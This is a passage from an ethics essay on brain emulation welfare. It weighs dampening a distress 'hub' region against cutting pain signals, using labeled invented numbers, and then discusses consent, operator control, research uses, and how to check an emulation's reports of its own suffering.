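### The argument for a hub intervention

The case for acting on a hub has four premises.

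1. Much of an emulation's distress does not come from nociception.
2. One region helps to make most kinds of distress unpleasant.
3. Weakening that region reduces suffering, and not just the signs of it.
4. The emulation gains more from this than it loses.

If all four are true, a hub intervention is worth doing, but it is better than a sensory cut only if its net benefit is larger.

The first premise is the safest. Metzinger (2013) treats suffering as a more complex class of experiences than pain. Bradley and Saad expect Emma to suffer from painful memories, confusion and mental impairment, and from tests in which she faces exclusion or bereavement, none of which requires a nociceptor. An emulation whose simulated body is never injured would have even less nociceptive distress than its original, so a larger share of any remaining distress would have other causes. That share would be different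 for a copy of someone with severe arthritis if the operators also copied the inflamed joints.

The second premise is the weakest, because overlapping circuits or a wider network fit the scans and lesion cases better than a single hub in the dorsal ACC does. Operators might find a better candidate by searching an emulated brain, since they could record every neuron at once instead of relying on blurred scans. But even with better tools, they cannot count on finding a hub.

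The third premise could fail even if the region is active in every kind of distress. The region might direct attention to a problem, or start an attempt to escape, while other regions make the experience unpleasant. Weakening it could then leave the emulation worse off. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), suffering may arise when a system is in a state it is averse to and cannot act on that aversion. An emulation that was as lonely as before but had lost the drive to seek company would be in this position. Even real relief might fade as the rest of the emulated brain adapted, and preventing that adaptation would interfere with learning.

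Whether the fourth premise is true depends partly on how badly off the emulation already is. Someone in unbearable distress might gladly give up some spontaneity for relief, but a contented person would gain very little by giving it up. A hub intervention therefore looks better as a treatment for an emulation that is suffering than as a default setting for every copy.

### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the second premise. Suppose an emulation would have 100 units of distress in a year, 20 of them caused by nociception. A sensory cut removes 90% of those 20 units, which is 18. A hub intervention removes half of the distress it reaches. If the hub is shared, the intervention reaches all 100 units and removes 50. If not, it reaches only the 20 nociceptive units and removes 10.

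Let p be the probability that the hub is shared. The hub intervention is expected to remove a fraction 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) of total distress, and the sensory cut removes 0.18. The hub intervention is therefore expected to remove more if 0.1 + 0.4p > 0.18, which means p > 0.2.

This ignores lost initiative and other harms. If they are as bad as 10 units of distress, subtracting 0.1 from the benefit of the hub intervention gives 0.4p > 0.18, so p must now be greater than 0.45. Changing a single input can also move the threshold a long way.

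| Change to the example | p needed without side effects | p needed if they cost 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Nociception causes 5% of distress | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Nociception causes 50% of distress | 0.80 | Cannot win |
| Hub intervention removes a quarter of what it reaches | 0.65 | Cannot win |
| Hub intervention removes three-quarters of what it reaches | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Sensory cut removes only half of nociceptive distress | Anything above 0 | 0.25 |
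| Hub intervention does nothing unless the hub is shared | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The fourth row is worth taking seriously because the average severity of pain in Cohen's patients fell by only about a fifth. A hub intervention that weak would be the better choice only if a shared hub were very likely, even if it had no side effects. Operators might do better than surgeons by turning the region down further, but the side effects would probably grow too.

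The example treats the hub as either completely shared or not shared at all, but the intervention might reach only some of the emulation's other distress, such as its dread but not its grief. The formula still applies if p stands for the expected share of non-nociceptive distress that the intervention reaches. With the original inputs and no side effects, the intervention would match the sensory cut if it reached a fifth of that distress. On present evidence, a value of p above 0.45 would be hard to defend for the dorsal ACC, but it is less clear whether p exceeds 0.2.

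The operators could also do both. The sensory cut leaves 82 units of distress. A hub intervention would then remove 41 more if the hub is shared and 1 more if it is not, or 1 + 40p on average. If its side effects are as bad as 10 units of distress, adding it is worthwhile when p is above 0.225. Doing both always removes 9 more units than a hub intervention alone, so the hub intervention alone makes sense only if the sensory cut has drawbacks of its own. Those drawbacks may be small in a body that cannot be injured. If so, the practical decision for many emulations would be whether to add a hub intervention to a sensory cut.

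The total number of units also doesn't show how concentrated the distress is. The 20 units from nociception might be a few hours of agony, and the other 80 might be mild worry over a whole year. Many people would want to prevent the agony first, even if more distress remained in total. With these numbers, the sensory cut prevents 90% of the agony and the hub intervention only half.

### Exact edits and comparison copies

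Operators of a sufficiently detailed emulation could reduce the activity of chosen cells by 10%, see what happened, and then try 20%. If relief began at 20% and initiative did not decline until 60%, they could stop in between. A coarse emulation might not allow such edits, because one simulated unit could stand for many neurons with different functions.

Reversing an edit would not be simple. The operators could restore the original settings, but the emulated brain would have learned and adapted in the meantime. They could instead go back to a saved copy, but that would erase everything the emulation had experienced since. The emulation might consider that loss a harm, for example if it had made a friend during the trial.

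Emulation would also make good placebo controls possible, which no cingulotomy study has had. The operators could start two identical copies from one saved state, alter the cingulate in one, and tell both that they might have received the edit. Neither would have a scar or headache to reveal whether it had been edited. An assessor who did not know which copy had been edited could then question both. However, even a thousand copies of one person would provide evidence about only one brain, so the result might not hold for a copy of someone else.

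If researchers burn both copies to test whether the edit helps, the unaltered control may suffer the burn in full, and a larger trial would multiply that suffering. Metzinger proposes a norm against aiming to create negative experiences in artificial systems, which this experiment would break. Deleting the control's memory afterwards would not undo what it had felt. Deleting the control altogether raises another problem, since Bradley and Saad argue that destroying a copy can wrong a distinct person.

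A less harmful design would start with an emulation that is already distressed and wants relief. The researchers could apply the edit and a sham edit in random order, an hour at a time, and let the emulation keep the real edit afterwards if it helped. They would not need to inflict new pain or create extra copies. But effects from one hour could carry over into the next, and the trial would be too short to detect slow changes, like those that seem to follow cingulotomy for OCD.

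### Lost pleasure and initiative

A hub that makes bad experiences unpleasant might also help make good ones pleasant. Saad and Bradley describe two possible extensions of AMP that would alter feelings more selectively. One contracts the negative part of the scale, so that the worst stimuli cause only mild pain. The other shifts the whole scale upwards, so that every experience feels better by the same amount. The invented ratings below compare these changes with a cruder one that halves all feeling.

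| Experience | Unaltered | Negative feelings cut to a quarter | Everything raised by 8 | All feelings halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | −8 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Insult | −4 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Dull afternoon | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Visit from a friend | 6 | 6 | 14 | 3 |

All three changes preserve the order of the experiences, so the emulation would still prefer a dull afternoon to an insult. Only the upward shift preserves the distances between them. In the second column, the burn is one point worse than the insult, so the emulation might try less hard to avoid the burn. Nobody knows how to make either of the selective changes, and a brain may not store its feelings on a single scale that anyone could shift.

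If a hub intervention halves all feeling, whether it helps depends on how the emulation's life is going. It improves a day with one burn and one visit from −2 to −1, but worsens a day with one burn and two visits from 4 to 2. This is another reason not to weaken the region by default in emulations whose lives are going well.

Initiative is harder to put on such a scale. Some people would accept a small loss of it in exchange for relief, while others would feel they had lost part of themselves. An emulation that started fewer conversations might also lose friends, and one that seldom acted without a prompt might never ask its operators to undo the change. The effects could last a very long time, since an emulation need not age as a body does.

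A sensory cut would put less at risk here, since people born without pain have no known lack of initiative.

### Consent

If the original person is still alive, the operators could ask for permission before the scan. Whether that permission would bind the copy is debatable, because the copy would live with the result. It might be better to start the emulation unaltered, explain both options and let it choose. This would expose it to some distress, but it could decide while its usual feelings were intact, including how it felt about losing them.

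Bradley and Saad describe several obstacles to valid consent from Emma. Her trainers shape her mind before she can agree to it. They also deceive her, so her consent could not be informed. And because her mind keeps changing, agreement at one stage would not guarantee agreement later. Bradley and Saad add that a procedure needs better evidence of consent when it mainly benefits someone else, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. An edit that relieved an emulation's grief at its own request would need less evidence of consent than one that made it a more contented worker.

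A hub intervention is also hard to evaluate, because it alters the feelings the emulation would use to judge it. An altered emulation might say that it is content and doesn't want to change back. That could be because its life is better, or because it no longer minds what it has lost. There is similar doubt about the cingulotomy patients who were glad they had the operation. A sensory cut is less of a problem because it directly changes only how the emulation feels about pain.

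Reversibility offers a partial answer. An emulation could live with the edit for a month, return to its original settings with its memories intact, and then decide from experience of both conditions whether to restore the edit. No cingulotomy patient has been able to make this comparison. The emulation's judgement could still be wrong, because relief is easy to undervalue once one is used to it, and the return of distress might feel worse by contrast.

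Bradley and Saad also discuss minds designed to welcome their fate. Their example, from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that joyfully flies into the sun because its makers built it to want to. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating Sun Probe would be wrong if the mission were trivial, because it would then lack proper self-respect. A similar objection applies to weakening an emulation's distress so that it will tolerate degrading work. The emulation might suffer less but still have a legitimate complaint that it no longer feels moved to make.

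Who controls the settings may matter as much as the original decision. Chomanski starts by defining a person as vulnerable to someone else if, to flourish, she needs something that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulation whose relief depends on one operator fits this definition closely.

Chomanski also imagines a device that lets one person alter another's mood, personality and intelligence by remote control. A genie offers to let a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, grow into a child with the device implanted, and to give a man called Balthasar sole control of the device. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy making others suffer. Real people fall between these extremes, so for Chomanski the answer depends on the institutions that constrain them.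 He prefers several competing institutions to one central authority.

An operator with access to an emulation's distress settings would have much of Balthasar's power. An operator who could turn distress down could also turn it up, as a punishment or by mistake. If the edit reduced initiative, the emulation would be less likely to complain or to look for a different operator. This is an inference from Cohen's tests, which did not measure whether patients stood up for themselves.

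### Whether an altered emulation is still useful to science

Scientists might use emulated animals in place of real ones, and pain relief could change their results. An emulated rat without nociceptive signals would be useless for testing a painkiller. It could also mislead researchers studying sleep, stress or wound care, because pain affects all three. A hub intervention would be more likely to distort studies of attention, choice and social behaviour. Researchers studying how rats learn might therefore do better with a sensory cut, provided the experiment used no painful stimuli.

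Researchers already face this problem when they give painkillers to laboratory animals, and they accept some effect on their results. With an emulation, they would have the advantage of knowing exactly what they had changed and could include it in their analysis.

Accuracy presents a harder problem, because an emulation's makers have to compare its behaviour with the original's to find out whether it is faithful. If they weaken its cingulate first, they may not be able to tell whether odd behaviour comes from the edit or from a mistake in the scan. If they leave the cingulate alone, the first faithful emulation will also be the first that can suffer fully. Shielding it from painful events would be a sensible compromise, since that changes nothing in the brain, but it would not help an emulation whose distress came from errors in the scan. Sandberg warns in Live Science that early scans may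 produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after.

### Mistaking quiet for happiness

According to Bradley and Saad, a company like OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. A hub intervention that reduced initiative but left the distress could serve that incentive well, because the emulation would complain less, work without protest and look content unless someone asked how it felt. Some lobotomy patients may have looked relieved for the same reason.

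Neural monitoring might not reveal the problem. If the operators treat high activity in the ACC as a sign of suffering, turning the ACC down will lower the reading whether or not the emulation feels any better. Other markers could fail less obviously, because researchers would have tested them in people with intact brains. In Greenspan's patient, heat no longer activated the midcingulate, yet he rated it as more unpleasant than before. The second step of AMP is therefore least reliable for the kind of edit that the first step forbids, which supports Saad and Bradley's caution.

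Asking the emulation is better. Sandberg suggests in Live Science that a human emulation could provide evidence that animals cannot, because people could ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. The operators would have to ask regularly rather than wait for complaints, since Cohen's patients answered questions normally but volunteered less. They should also ask separately about intensity, unpleasantness, grief and fear. Someone with no stake in the answers should ask the questions, because an emulation that knows its operators can delete it has a reason to say that it is fine.

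An emulation's unprompted remarks could provide a check on its answers. Suppose it makes 12 complaints and 30 other remarks a day before the edit. If it makes 4 complaints and 10 other remarks afterwards, both have fallen by two-thirds, and it may only be talking less. If it makes 4 complaints and still makes 30 other remarks, relief is a better explanation. The operators could also offer it an effective painkiller or a day off in exchange for giving up something small. If it said it was content but kept accepting the trade, they would have a reason to doubt its answer, though a refusal might only reflect a loss of drive.

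The faster the emulation runs, the more frequent the checks would have to be. Software brains could easily run a million times faster than human ones, according to Ars Technica. If an operator asked once a day how an emulation running at that speed felt, it would experience more than 2,700 years between answers.
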